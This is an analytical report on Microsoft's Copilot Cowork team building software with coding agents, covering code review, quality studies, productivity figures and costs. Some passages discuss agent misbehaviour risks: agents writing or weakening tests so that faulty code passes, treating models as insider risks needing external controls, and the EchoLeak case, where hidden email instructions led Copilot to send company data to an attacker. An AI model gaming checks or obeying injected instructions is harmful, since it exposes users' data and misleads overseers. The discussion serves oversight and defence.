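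Running a factory also takes continual maintenance. Lopopolo's team at one point spent every Friday, a fifth of its working week, cleaning up poor code that agents had written. It later gave much of this work to other agents, which searched the codebase for departures from written principles and proposed fixes. Brekelmans says his six practices are lessons for others to adapt, not a recipe for matching his team's output. A team that copied Cowork's process in detail might find parts of it obsolete when the models next improve. Nadella gave Orosz similar advice about products built on AI, telling him, "Don't be in love with what you built."

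### Moving a live product from Python to Rust

Brekelmans's main example of the practices working together is the team's move of Cowork's runtime from the programming language Python to another, Rust, after the worldwide release. Python is quick to write, but many mistakes appear only when the faulty line runs. Rust code must be more precise, and the compiler rejects many errors before the program can run, including some that occur when two tasks try to change the same data. This helps in a software factory because an agent can read the compiler's messages and correct its code before any reviewer looks at it. Rust programs also tend to run faster and use less memory, which matters for a service that carries out long tasks on Microsoft's servers.

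The team had less than 20 weeks for the move, between the release on 16 June and Brekelmans's account of 2 November. Microsoft was also billing customers from the day of the release, with a grace period until 1 July for organisations that had used the preview, according to RCPmag's *Microsoft announces general availability of Copilot Cowork* (2026). A task's price depends partly on how long it runs, so a slow new runtime could have annoyed customers and raised their bills.

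Programmers have traditionally been wary of rewriting programs from scratch. In 2000 the software writer Joel Spolsky called it the worst strategic mistake a software company could make, citing the web browser company Netscape. A team that rewrites its code can spend years getting back to where it started while competitors add features. Agents seem to have made such rewrites more practical. GitHub moved the runtime of its Copilot to Rust in about 14.5 weeks, according to InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026). Toub (2026), in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, wrote that a rewrite of that size "wasn't affordable before agents".

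But a rewrite also suits agents unusually well, because the old program can serve as a detailed specification. Engineers can give the old and new versions the same task and compare what they do. For Cowork the comparison would be imperfect, since a language model may word a briefing differently each time, but both versions should still call the right tools and wait for the user's approval at the right points. A new feature has no earlier version for comparison. The Cowork code was also less than a year old, and Brekelmans, who had started the project, was still there to explain it.

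The move is therefore good evidence that the team can direct agents through a large and risky change to a product in use, but weaker evidence that agents could design such a product. It also lends some support to Nadella's claim that code is now an output, because the team replaced the code of a central part of Cowork within months of writing it and kept the service running.

### A comparison with OpenAI's team

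OpenAI's project resembles Cowork closely enough for a comparison. The table sets Lopopolo's figures beside those that Microsoft has given.

| | Copilot Cowork | OpenAI's internal product |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Empty repository, January 2026 | Empty repository, late August 2025 |
| Engineers | A "handful" at first; nine merged backend changes on 21 October | Three at first, later seven |
| Time | About four and a half months to worldwide release | Five months to an internal test version |
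| Code written by agents | Most | All |
| Reported output | 1,211 merged pull requests in one day | About 1,500 merged pull requests and a million lines of code in five months |
| Users | Almost 400 of the Fortune 500 | Hundreds of OpenAI employees and some outside testers |

The output figures cover such different periods that they are little help in judging which team was faster. The team sizes are more informative. The Instagram example showed that Microsoft's platforms, rather than its factory, could explain the size of the Cowork team. But OpenAI's three engineers built a substantial product in a few months without Work IQ or Microsoft 365, which makes it more likely that agents contributed a good deal in both cases.

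Lopopolo also estimated the difference agents made, which Nadella did not. He thought the product had taken about a tenth of the time it would have taken to write by hand. This is the team's own estimate, and nobody built the same product by hand to test it. A million lines of code is not a reliable measure of size either, since agents can easily write more code than a task needs.

The two teams faced different risks. OpenAI's users were mostly colleagues, who could tolerate faults and report them directly. Its engineers came to leave nearly all the reviewing to agents because they thought mistakes were easy to fix and waiting for review held up too much work. A mistake in Cowork could expose a customer's email, so Microsoft's engineers have good reason to keep reviewing the riskier changes themselves. A factory for a product like that will need more human attention per change than OpenAI's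 did, and so perhaps a larger team.

Both companies also sell coding agents and benefit from stories of small teams that succeed with them, while teams that tried the same thing and failed have little reason to publish. Allowing for this bias, a weaker form of Nadella's second premise is believable. The factory probably lets a few engineers build much more than they could by hand, but neither company has measured how many engineers it saves. Both teams also started with an empty repository and described their products after less than a year of work. Lopopolo acknowledged that his team did not yet know how well the structure of a codebase written entirely by agents would hold up over years.

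## Checking code that agents write

The third premise of Nadella's argument is that the factory's output is good enough in quality and cost. Quality comes first, because low cost doesn't make up for code that loses customers' files. Quality depends on how well the Cowork team can tell good changes from bad ones when agents write far more code than people can read.

### Why people can't read everything

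If carefully reading one pull request takes ten minutes, reading all 1,211 from 21 October would take 12,110 minutes. The nine engineers who merged them have 4,320 minutes between them in an eight-hour day, so they would need almost three working days to read one day's changes, even if they did nothing else. If each engineer spent two hours a day on review, they could read 108 changes, about 9% of the total.

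Ten minutes per change is an assumption, and a one-line change takes less time to read. But even at three minutes per change, reading would take more than 80% of each developer's day.

Other teams have met the same limit. According to Assembled's *Code review bottlenecks*, pull requests at the company, which makes customer-support software, grew to 2.5 times their earlier size after engineers adopted agents, while the number of human reviewers stayed the same. In DX's podcast interview *How Microsoft sees engineering bottlenecks changing with AI*, Tim Bozarth, a corporate vice president at Microsoft who works on developer tools, estimates that engineers used to spend more than 90% of their time creating and operating software. He says planning and validation now hold up the work on the most advanced teams, and he expects that to last for several years.

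Bozarth also thinks that the main problem is a team's lack of confidence in its changes, rather than a shortage of reviewers, as people often describe it. Reading code is only one way to gain that confidence. A team can also run tests, or release a change to a few users and watch what happens. Each method misses some problems, so the quality of a factory depends on how its engineers combine them.

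### What each kind of check can miss

Automated tests run the code and compare the result with what an engineer expects. They are fast and easy to repeat, but they find only the faults that somebody thought to test for. In the earlier example of a fix to stop Cowork from proposing preparation time during lunch, a test might check only that no proposal falls between noon and one o'clock, and so pass a change that fails for everyone who eats at two. If an agent writes both the code and the test, it can put the same misunderstanding into both. Microsoft's .NET team, which maintains a widely used programming platform, had trouble with AI-generated tests that may treat wrong behaviour as correct, according to daily.dev's *Ten months with Copilot Coding Agent in dotnet/runtime*.

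A second model can read the change alongside its specification and find problems that no test covers. Copilot already accounts for more than one in five code reviews on GitHub, according to GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting*. It comments in 71% of its reviews. In the other 29%, the developer can't tell whether the code is good or Copilot missed a fault. GitHub tracks whether developers like the comments and whether they resolve the flagged issues before merging, but both measures cover only problems that Copilot found. GitHub also tests Copilot on code with known faults, which could show what it misses, but doesn't report the share it catches.

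Nadella's answer to shared blind spots is to have a model from a different family do the review. That could let fewer faults through. Suppose that 5% of a day's 1,211 changes, about 60, contain a fault, and that each of two reviewers misses one fault in five. Both will miss 12 of the 60 if they always miss the same faults, but only two or three if their misses are unrelated.

Real models probably fall somewhere in between. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. The result suggests that switching model families helps less than Nadella's comparison with an athlete and a referee implies, although answering test questions is different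 from reviewing code. Two models from different companies can also misread a vague specification in the same way.

A human reviewer can ask whether the specification itself was right. But people tire, and tidy code may falsely reassure them. GitHub's *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here’s how to review them* cites a January 2026 study, *More Code, Less Reuse*, which found that reviewers felt better about approving agent-written code even though it brought more redundancy and technical debt, meaning shortcuts that make later changes harder. A reviewer who reads only the risky changes also depends on the person or tool that sorts them. For example, a lunch-hour fix may look routine even though it opens access to colleagues' calendars.

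Monitoring can catch some errors that everyone missed before release. Engineers can release a change to a small group of users first (a canary release) and withdraw it if errors rise. This works well for crashes and slow responses, but badly when Cowork attaches the wrong file to an email, because the program runs normally and only the customer can see the mistake. If the file was confidential and someone has already read it, repairing the code won't undo the disclosure.

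### How the Cowork team divides the work

Cowork's engineers save their own attention mainly for risky changes and for cases where the checks or reviewers disagree, as Brekelmans described in Jaloza. This is a sensible use of their limited time. Disagreement is a useful signal because it takes no extra work to collect and often points to a change that is hard to judge.

But this method fails when all the reviewers miss the same fault, because they then agree and the change looks safe. In the example above, both reviewers overlooked 12 faults, so no disagreement would alert a person to them. An engineer would see one only if an automated test failed, the team's rules marked the change as risky, or something went wrong after release.

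The team therefore needs to know how good its checks are, and testing them is one of its six practices. The usual method is to plant a fault and see whether the checks catch it. An engineer could take a copy of the calendar code, delete the line that keeps Cowork out of colleagues' calendars, and run the checks. If they all pass, the team has found a gap in its checks before an agent's mistake gets through it. Programmers call this mutation testing when they use it on automated tests, and it also works on agent reviewers.

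GitHub inadvertently made Copilot's code reviews worse while trying to improve them. Engineers replaced the tools that Copilot used to explore code with better-maintained ones. GitHub's *Better tools made Copilot code review worse* reports that, in benchmarks, reviews then cost more and caught fewer issues. The cause was the instructions, which did not suit the way a reviewer reads a pull request. After the engineers rewrote them, the average review cost about 20% less than before, with the same quality. Without the benchmarks, they might have noticed only that Copilot was making fewer comments, which can be mistaken for a sign of better code.

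Random sampling would cover kinds of fault that nobody thought to plant. If the nine engineers together read 30 randomly chosen approved changes a day, at ten minutes per change, each would spend about 33 minutes a day reading. If they found no serious faults in the 600 changes they read over 20 working days, they could be about 95% confident that fewer than one approved change in 200 had a serious fault that a careful reader would notice. At October's peak rate, that could still mean up to six such changes a day, so a team this productive needs very good checks.

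### Intelligence without authority

Even good checks are of little use if an agent can ignore them. Nadella has made this point at least twice. In an essay posted on X on 10 October, he told companies to treat every advanced model as an insider risk, meaning someone with trusted access who could do harm by mistake or under an attacker's control. *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he wanted the controls on what a model can reach and do to sit outside the model. He also wrote that no model should check its own work, that audits should not depend on the model under review, and that an authorised person should always be able to stop a model mid-task.

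He used the same term a month later to explain to Orosz why systems should separate authority from intelligence. He said that unreliable intelligence with authority creates "a massive insider risk problem", as quoted in buckleyPLANET's *Satya Nadella Just Gave the Best Agent Governance Advice* (2026). Buckley compares a model to a brilliant new hire, who still wouldn't get access to the finance system on the first day. He adds that an unsure employee will usually say so, while a model tends to carry on.

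Cowork's rule that agents can propose changes but cannot decide what is allowed is a version of this. In practice, such a rule has to be built into the agents' permissions, not just their instructions. An agent might have permission to open a pull request but not to merge it, while a separate program merges it only after the required checks have passed, however persuasive the agent's description of the change is.

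Microsoft stands to gain from Nadella's advice, as Neely (2026) points out in *Microsoft warns customers not to trust the AI it sells*, because it also sells Guardian Agents, a product that monitors a company's other agents. Neely still finds the warning credible, because companies rarely criticize systems in which they have invested billions. The Cowork team applies the same principle to its own code, which is another reason to take the warning seriously.

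Letting agents write code but not merge it limits what a bad agent can do, but a program with sole authority to merge will still release faulty code if the checks it relies on are weak.

### A check that can fail

Buckley's objection to the software factory starts from that weakness. He argues in buckleyPLANET that an agent's report that it has finished proves nothing, and that proof requires a check that can fail and that the agent cannot rewrite. He credits the idea to a developer who posts on X as Arcos. Arcos used to limit himself to a few coding agents because he had to read everything they wrote. After building a layer of checks, he ran 30 agents and read only the four reports on work that had not passed. Arcos does not count a second model's approval as verification, calling it a group chat, and Buckley agrees.

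Brekelmans's account addresses most of this, since Cowork's agents do not make the final decision and the team tests its checks. The Rust compiler is also the kind of check Buckley wants, because an agent's arguments cannot change its result.

How well tests check agents' code depends on who can change the tests. Even cautious teams can overlook this. Assembled began automatic approval with pull requests that changed only tests, which it considered the safest possible experiment. Such a change cannot break the product directly, but if it weakens a test, a later change that breaks the product can get through. GitHub's human-only guardrails are a better model for the most important tests.

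It would also help to know whether Cowork's checks reject any changes, which a count of merged pull requests can't show. Microsoft reports that engineers merged 535 of the coding agent's 878 pull requests in .NET's main codebase, so some of the agent's proposals there weren't merged. The equivalent figure for Cowork would show how much its checks filter out.

However, Buckley goes too far in dismissing review by a second model. Once engineers have tested a reviewing model on a few hundred planted faults, they know roughly how often it misses one and can judge how far to rely on it. It may also catch faults that nobody foresaw and so nobody wrote tests for. The group-chat criticism applies to a reviewing model that nobody has tested, or one that drops its objections when the agent that wrote the code argues against them.

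### Studies of agent-written code

How much checking agents' code needs depends on how good it is. Studies from 2025 found many faults in code written by AI, though nearly all the models they tested are now well out of date.

Security results were the worst. Veracode, which sells security testing, gave more than 100 models 80 programming tasks that each had a secure and an insecure solution, and reported in its *2025 GenAI Code Security Report* that 45% of the results contained a security flaw. Newer and larger models were better at writing code that ran, but no better at making it secure. Veracode's tasks were short exercises, whereas *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao et al., 2025) used 200 feature requests from real open-source projects. An agent running Claude 4 Sonnet produced working code for 61% of them, but only 10.5% of its solutions were both working and secure. The researchers had chosen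 features that human programmers had originally implemented with a vulnerability, so the tasks were unusually easy to implement insecurely, and the result does not show that people would have done better.

Passing tests was also a poor guide to whether a maintainer would want the code. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 tasks from large open-source projects. In *Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation* (2025), it reported that 38% of the attempts passed the maintainers' tests. The researchers read the passing solutions and judged that none was ready to merge, because of problems such as missing documentation, inadequate tests or poor code quality.

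The best evidence on maintainability comes from whole projects over time. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared about 800 open-source projects that had adopted the AI editor Cursor with similar projects that had not. Adopters wrote much more code at first, but the gain faded after about two months. Warnings from static analysis software, which looks for likely faults without running the code, rose by about 30%, and code complexity rose by about 41%. Both increases lasted, and He, Miller and colleagues found that the added complexity later slowed the projects down.

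In December 2025, CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, examined 470 open-source pull requests and found about 1.7 times as many issues in those written with AI as in those written by people alone. It counted the issues with its own tool, and the two groups may have contained different kinds of work, so the exact ratio means little.

Coding agents have improved so much since these studies that the studies' percentages can't be applied to the code that Cowork's agents write today. The gap between code that passes its tests and code that is secure and easy to change is more likely to have lasted, because it comes partly from what tests measure. Most of these studies also examined a model's code before anyone had checked it, and a factory could reject many of the same faults automatically. Static analysis tools already find the warnings that He and colleagues counted, and a team could refuse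 to merge any change that adds one. Redundant code and needless complexity are harder to catch, since each change can be acceptable alone while the codebase as a whole gets worse. The Cowork codebase is still too young for that kind of damage to show fully.

### Cowork's own record

There is little public evidence on how reliably Cowork works. At the June release, according to RCPmag, Microsoft ranked it among its Copilot and agent products with the highest satisfaction and cited a team that had used it to compare nearly 4,000 files across two versions of a product, which would otherwise have taken weeks. Satisfaction is limited evidence of reliability, because customers can be pleased with the time they save and not notice if 30 of the 4,000 comparisons are wrong.

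Adoption is somewhat better evidence. Cowork kept spreading among the Fortune 500 while the team was replacing the runtime. Administrators can switch it off, so frequent and serious failures would probably have slowed that growth, though rarer faults might not have.

The Outlook outage that Nadella apologised for in November should not be counted against Cowork. Outlook is a different product with a much older codebase. Faulty code may not have caused the outage, and even if it did, an agent may not have written it.

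Cowork's engineers have to test how the whole system behaves when someone is trying to trick it, because a reviewer who reads one change at a time could approve every line and still miss an attack. In June 2025 the security firm Aim Security disclosed a vulnerability to this kind of attack in Microsoft 365 Copilot, called EchoLeak. An attacker could send an employee an email containing hidden instructions, and when Copilot later drew on that email to answer a question, it could send company data to the attacker without the employee clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said that no customers had been affected. EchoLeak predates Cowork and is not evidence about code written by agents, but Cowork reads the same kind of email and can also act on what it reads, so it could face similar attacks.

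Comparing Cowork with other Microsoft teams on the share of changes that engineers had to withdraw after release, and on the number of faults that reached customers, would give much better evidence of quality. Microsoft may well have these figures, since Bozarth told DX that the company measures its engineering by speed, ease and quality together, with a rule that nobody should celebrate a gain in one that makes another materially worse.

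## What 1,211 pull requests in a day shows

Even if all its code passes every check, the factory may not be worth running if it produces little of value or costs too much. The best-known figure for the Cowork factory's output is Brekelmans's count, in Jaloza, of the 1,211 pull requests that nine engineers merged into the backend's main branch on 21 October 2026. The count is exact, but it covers only merges on one day and is much less informative about productivity than it looks.

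### One merge every three and a half minutes

The figure is about 135 pull requests per engineer. In an eight-hour day, each engineer would have merged one every three and a half minutes, and the team one every 24 seconds. Agents can work through the night, but even over 24 hours the team would have averaged one every 71 seconds.

The figure is impressive as engineering. Each change must pass the team's checks and fit shared code that every earlier merge has altered. In many teams, slow tests or one busy approver would keep merges well below a hundred a day. The figure is good evidence that the Cowork team has removed those obstacles.

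The count comes from a single day, which may have been far busier than usual, and Brekelmans does not offer it as a target for other teams. The headline figure in Honeycomb's *30 to 70 PRs a Day* comes from peak weekdays, and the company's average across all calendar days was about half as high. Honeycomb's busiest days were Wednesdays, when its engineers have no meetings, and Cowork's count was also from a Wednesday, 21 October. If Cowork's usual rate were half of that day's, the team would still merge about 600 pull requests a day, an extraordinary number.

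### Activity, output, outcome and productivity

Activity is work that leaves a countable trace, such as a merged pull request or a commit (a saved set of code changes). Output is finished work available to users, such as a new feature or release. An outcome is a change that results from people using the output, such as an account manager preparing for a meeting in ten minutes instead of an hour. Productivity is the value of the output or outcomes divided by everything used to produce them, including people's time, computing and tokens.

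The count of 1,211 pull requests measures activity. Dividing it by nine gives activity per engineer, which resembles productivity but leaves out the value of the changes and most of their cost.

The same work can also produce very different numbers of pull requests. Suppose Cowork sends fifty kinds of calendar message, each with its own file of code, and all of them lack a time zone. Customers would get the same improvement whether one agent corrected all fifty files in a single pull request or fifty agents each corrected one file in a separate pull request.

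Splitting work into small pull requests makes each change easier to check and undo, and makes agents working in parallel less likely to interfere with each other. This is sound practice, but it also raises the count, which can exaggerate how much the team got done. If the average improvement to Cowork took fifty pull requests, the team made about 24 improvements that day. Mistakes also raise the count, because a faulty change, its removal and a second attempt add up to three pull requests.

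The changes were probably small, because average sizes from other projects would imply an unlikely amount of new code for a backend that was less than ten months old. Microsoft reported that the coding agent's 535 merged pull requests in .NET's main codebase added over 95,000 lines, or about 178 each. At that average, the Cowork team would have added some 215,000 lines in a day. At the average in OpenAI's project, about 670 lines, it would have added more than 800,000, most of what OpenAI's engineers merged in five months.

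No single measure would be enough to assess developer productivity. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund, 2026) reviewed 45 papers on AI coding assistants and found 187 different measures of productivity and related effects. A typical paper used only about five. Part of the review uses SPACE, a framework that divides developer productivity into satisfaction and well-being, performance, activity, communication and collaboration, and efficiency and flow. Of these five dimensions, a count of pull requests covers only activity.

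Activity is also a worse measure when people know their employer is watching it. In AI Engineer's *Software Engineering + AI* (2026), Orosz, the podcast host, described reports from large technology companies that token counts are treated as a sign of performance, which can lead employees to use more AI just to show they use it enough. If a manager set a target of 135 pull requests a day, developers would split their work into smaller pull requests to meet it.

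### Other teams' counts

Other teams have published high counts too. Vincent Koc, a core maintainer of the open-source AI agent OpenClaw, said in a conference talk that the project peaked at 800 commits a day, according to AI Engineer's write-up, *Dark Factory* (2026). The payments company Stripe has agents called Minions, whose pull requests contain no code written by people. The review *Vibe Coding* (2026) puts their output at more than 1,300 merged pull requests a week.

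| Project | Reported count | Period | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cowork backend | 1,211 merged pull requests | One day in October 2026 | Nine engineers |
| Honeycomb's main codebase | About 74 merged pull requests | A peak weekday in April 2026 | At least 64 engineers |
| Stripe's Minions | More than 1,300 merged pull requests | A week | Engineers across the company |
| .NET's main codebase | 535 merged pull requests from one coding agent | Ten months | The .NET team and its reviewers |
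| OpenClaw | 800 commits | A peak day | 10 to 15 core maintainers, all with other jobs |

The table's figure per engineer is more than a hundred times higher for Cowork than for Honeycomb, where even the peak day comes to little more than one merge each. Much of the gap probably comes from how the teams divide their work and what the work is, since so large a difference in productivity is hard to believe between professionals with access to similar models. Honeycomb's engineers maintain a codebase of two million lines that customers already rely on, while Cowork's was new. The Stripe and .NET figures count only pull requests that agents wrote.

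OpenClaw's figure is in commits, and a pull request can contain one commit or dozens, so 800 commits could be 800 pull requests or fewer than a hundred. Koc also reported making nearly 3,000 commits himself on 15 March, far more than the 800 he gave as the whole project's peak, so the two figures can't measure the same thing. AI Engineer cautions that neither is a common benchmark of productivity or evidence of quality.

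Comparing a team's count with its own earlier counts is more useful than comparing it with another company's, because habits differ more between companies than they change within a team. Honeycomb's peak-day merges rose about 2.5-fold between early 2025 and April 2026. Some of the increase was new capacity, but engineers also merged fewer changes without AI, so some AI-assisted changes replaced work they would have done anyway. Honeycomb calls throughput "an input metric, not the product". Microsoft could make a similar comparison by publishing Cowork's weekly merges since January alongside the number of features released.

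### What studies of developers have found

A better test compares similar work with and without AI. Microsoft, Accenture and a large electronics manufacturer each ran an early test like this with GitHub Copilot, when it mainly completed code. According to MIT Sloan, some of their engineers got the tool before others. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) reports an average gain of 26% among 4,867 developers, concentrated among junior ones.

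METR found the opposite in the first half of 2025. Sixteen experienced developers worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each task. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The tools have changed so much since then that the trial is now mainly of historical interest.

METR's follow-up, which began in August 2025, covered 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimated that AI cut the time per task by 18% for the returning developers (with a confidence interval from 38% less time to 9% more) and by 4% for the new ones (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include no effect.

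METR considers even these estimates unreliable and probably too low. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it, the kind that would show the largest gain. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have put off some developers. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and estimated a 6% speed-up overall and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. The reanalysis could not include the tasks that developers never submitted.

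Some developers in the follow-up ran an agent on one task while they worked on another, and found it hard to say how long each had taken. This problem would be much worse in a trial of the Cowork team. Nobody could say how many minutes an engineer spent on one of 135 changes, so a useful experiment would have to compare whole teams or whole projects.

Microsoft has studied its own engineers on a much larger scale, though without assigning the tools at random. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) examines the company's introduction of Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI, two agents that developers direct by typing commands. For engineers who were using either tool in the second week of January, the paper estimates how many pull requests they would have merged without the tool, based on colleagues who never used one. By the end of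 April, the adopters had merged about 24% more than that estimate (interval 14.5% to 33.7%), and the gain did not clearly fade. Most of them could already use Copilot in their code editors, so the 24% measures what the newer agents added.

In a second analysis, Murphy-Hill and colleagues compared each engineer's weeks with and without the agents. Engineers merged 15% more pull requests in weeks when they used an agent on three days, and 50% more when they used one on five or more. They may have used agents in weeks when their work was better suited to them, so the agents may not have caused the whole difference. The researchers work for Microsoft, which sells one of the tools. They acknowledge that counting merged pull requests favors small, frequent changes and may miss declines in quality.

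Their results give some idea of what ordinary use of agents could do for a team of Cowork's size. With a 24% gain, eleven developers would merge as many pull requests as about 14 without the new tools. With a 50% gain, they would match 16 or 17. Either gain would be useful, but neither would let a team of eleven replace a department of fifty.

More pull requests need not mean proportionally more software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, comparing each one who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. They estimated that the combined effect of code completion, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work alone was 17.3 times as many lines of code and 2.5 times as many pull requests, but only 1.3 times as many releases. In four app marketplaces,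 the number of new apps rose, but their total use during their first three months did not.

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains by bottlenecks in the human work that follows coding, such as review. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces and that human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. A simplified, one-stage version of their model shows how strong the effect is. Let C be the amount of code and H the human work needed to review and release it, give them equal weight, and set both to 1 at the start. Output is then

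Y = (½C⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

where the exponent −3 comes from 1 − 1/0.25. If C doubles and H stays the same, output rises by 21%. If C rises tenfold, output rises by 26%, and any amount of further code adds almost nothing.

The Cowork team may avoid part of this limit because it has also handed routine review to agents, which lets H grow without more engineers. But the engineers still decide what customers need, and adding agents does not increase their capacity to do that. The study is limited as evidence here because it is observational, measures quality only indirectly and does not cover software that companies build for other companies or for their own staff.

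Developers themselves report larger gains. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April about how much AI increased the value of their work, not just its speed. Respondents put the value at about twice what it would have been without AI. Such estimates can be far off. In METR's 2025 trial, people overestimated the effect of AI on their time by about 40 percentage points. Wittig and colleagues found a smaller gap in the same direction across the literature, with positive results for 71% of perception-based measures and 55% of objective ones.

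None of these studies tested a software factory, and coding models have improved since the researchers collected their data. OpenAI's team, whose way of working was closer to Cowork's, estimated a tenfold saving in time. Cowork's gain could therefore be well above the 24% at Microsoft as a whole. But eleven developers would have to be about four and a half times as productive to do the work of fifty, and none of the studies found an effect that large on pull requests or releases.

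### What a fair cost comparison needs

The cost of a software factory includes the engineers' pay, the tokens their agents use, the computing that runs the tests, and later maintenance of the code. Microsoft's headline figures for Cowork are the number of engineers, the number of merges and the time to release. These allow a rough estimate of the engineers' pay, but not of the other costs.

According to Microsoft's *The next measure of AI momentum is work transformed* (2026), the core team grew from three engineers at the start to nine at worldwide release. Over four and a half months, that comes to between 13.5 and 40.5 engineer-months of work. The engineers' pay is private, but at the $150 an hour that METR paid experienced developers in 2025, a 160-hour month would cost $24,000. The team's labour would then have cost roughly $324,000 to $972,000, which is very little for a product that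 hundreds of large companies now use.

The real labour cost was probably well above that. Microsoft also pays for benefits, offices and shares, and according to the same statement, "many employees have contributed to Cowork" outside the core team. The time they spent is the largest unknown in the labour cost.

Token use is even harder to guess. One of Honeycomb's heaviest Claude Code users used 199 million tokens in 30 days. Murphy-Hill and colleagues cite an April report in Fortune that Meta's heaviest user averaged 281 billion in a 30-day period. At $5 per million tokens, the price Fortune used, the Honeycomb engineer's tokens would cost about $1,000 a month, or 4% of the $24,000 in pay. The Meta employee's would cost $1.4 million, nearly 60 times the pay.

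At $150 an hour, the Cowork team's nine engineers cost $10,800 for an eight-hour day, or about $9 for each of the 1,211 pull requests. At $5 per million tokens, $9 buys about 1.8 million tokens, which is the break-even point. If the average pull request used more than that, counting agent reviews and abandoned attempts, the tokens cost more than the engineers.

It could easily have used more tokens. The Honeycomb engineer averaged about nine million per session. If each of the 1,211 pull requests had used that many, the day's tokens would have cost about $55,000, as much as a day's pay for 46 more engineers. The factory would then save money only if a team without agents needed more than 55 people to do the same work. But small changes should take fewer tokens, and model providers commonly charge less for text a model has already read. Microsoft may also pay less than the public price, so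 its bill could be a small fraction of $55,000.

Kristensen and Klicius (2026) explain in *How we make AI coding more cost efficient without sacrificing task quality* that shorter outputs can increase the bill, and they look for waste across the complete coding task. For Cowork, it would make sense to measure the cost of each finished improvement, including all its failed attempts. In Windows Central's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella says AI tokenmaxxing is costly*, Nadella admits to "tokenmaxxing", or using as many tokens as possible, and calls it addictive.

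Tests need computing power of their own. If the checks on each change occupied a server for 20 minutes, which is only an assumption, 1,211 changes would take about 400 server-hours, enough to keep 17 servers busy for a full day. When Koc kept 70 to 80 separate working copies of OpenClaw's code on one machine, their combined tests overwhelmed it. He found computing power and his own ability to keep track of the agents more limiting than tokens.

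Maintenance work comes later and can last for years. Honeycomb's codebase doubled in 16.5 months, compared with nearly three years for the previous doubling, and all the added code needs upkeep. Its incidents, or failures that engineers had to respond to, rose from about 18.5 a quarter in 2024 to 53 in the second quarter of 2026. That is a 2.9-fold increase, while pull requests rose about 2.5-fold. If Cowork followed the same pattern, a tenfold rise in merges would bring roughly a tenfold rise in failures, and the cost of the factory should include the time engineers spent on them.

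All this has to be compared with a realistic alternative, such as a larger team without agents that releases Cowork on the same date, or a team of nine that releases it much later. For some work, the alternative is not to do it at all. GitHub moved its Copilot runtime to 800,000 lines of Rust, for example, which Toub considered unaffordable before agents. The choice of alternative can reverse the result, because a token bill that looks extravagant next to nine salaries may look small next to sixty, or next to the cost of a year in which Anthropic sold an office agent and Microsoft had none.

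## Whether the model fits older and shared software

Nearly all of Microsoft's software is older than Cowork, and other products depend on much of it. The fourth premise of Nadella's argument is that other software teams can work as the Cowork team does. For that to be true, they must be able to work that way on code that customers already rely on and that people mostly wrote by hand. The best evidence comes from two projects, one on the .NET runtime and one on GitHub's Copilot. The same engineer, Stephen Toub, wrote up both.

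### Why Cowork was an easy case

Cowork's developers started with an empty repository and had no outside customers until about March 2026. In those first weeks they could change how Cowork stored a plan, or drop a feature, without breaking anything a customer relied on. They could also arrange the code to suit agents as they wrote it. Shaping a codebase for parallel work, as Brekelmans recommends in Jaloza, takes far less effort in new code than in millions of old lines that other people are still editing. The team later moved to Rust while customers were using Cowork, but the code was still so new that this was only a mild test of the method on existing software.

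Existing users add requirements even to a much smaller program. Downie (2026), in *Making the migration affordable*, recalls moving the blogging program DasBlog, about 40,000 lines of code, to a newer web framework from 2017 onwards. The new version had to accept people's existing settings, themes and passwords and keep old web addresses working. Someone designing a blogging program from scratch would not think to list these requirements. If an agent's specification left out the existing passwords, the new version could pass all its tests and still lock every user out.

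### Windows and GitHub

Orosz raised this objection with Nadella on the podcast. He said start-ups can build a software factory from nothing, but Microsoft has complicated, profitable products with real customers. In the version Huxiu published, Nadella largely agreed. His first example was the factory that the Windows team is building for security repairs. Windows still has its old build system, and he said getting an agent's patch to pass smoothly through it is harder than getting AI to write the algorithm.

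Repairing faults in Windows is a narrower job than building Cowork. A crash record or a known vulnerability gives the agent a definite fault to repair, and nearly everything else about Windows should stay as it is. The Windows team also has less freedom to change how it works. Brekelmans's team changed its process every few weeks as the agents improved, but a change to the Windows build system affects everyone else who uses that system.

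Nadella's other example was GitHub, which has had to rebuild parts of the systems that store and transfer code because so many agents run by other people now work there. In *Microsoft 2.5*, Foley (2026) reported for the technology news site GeekWire in October that GitHub was about 60% through a move to Microsoft's Azure cloud, while also dealing with capacity problems and outages. Every change an agent proposes needs storage and usually a round of tests, so a team that multiplies its output also multiplies the load on the shared systems and the engineers who run them. Those systems can easily handle one team like Cowork's, but a thousand such teams, each merging 600 pull requests a day, would send them 600,000 merges a day.

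Nadella's position is more cautious than the word "template" suggests. He described the change at Microsoft as gradual. He does not want a separate AI group that leaves everyone else working the old way, and he expects all the core engineering teams to apply the new tools to their hardest existing systems.

### A coding agent in the .NET runtime

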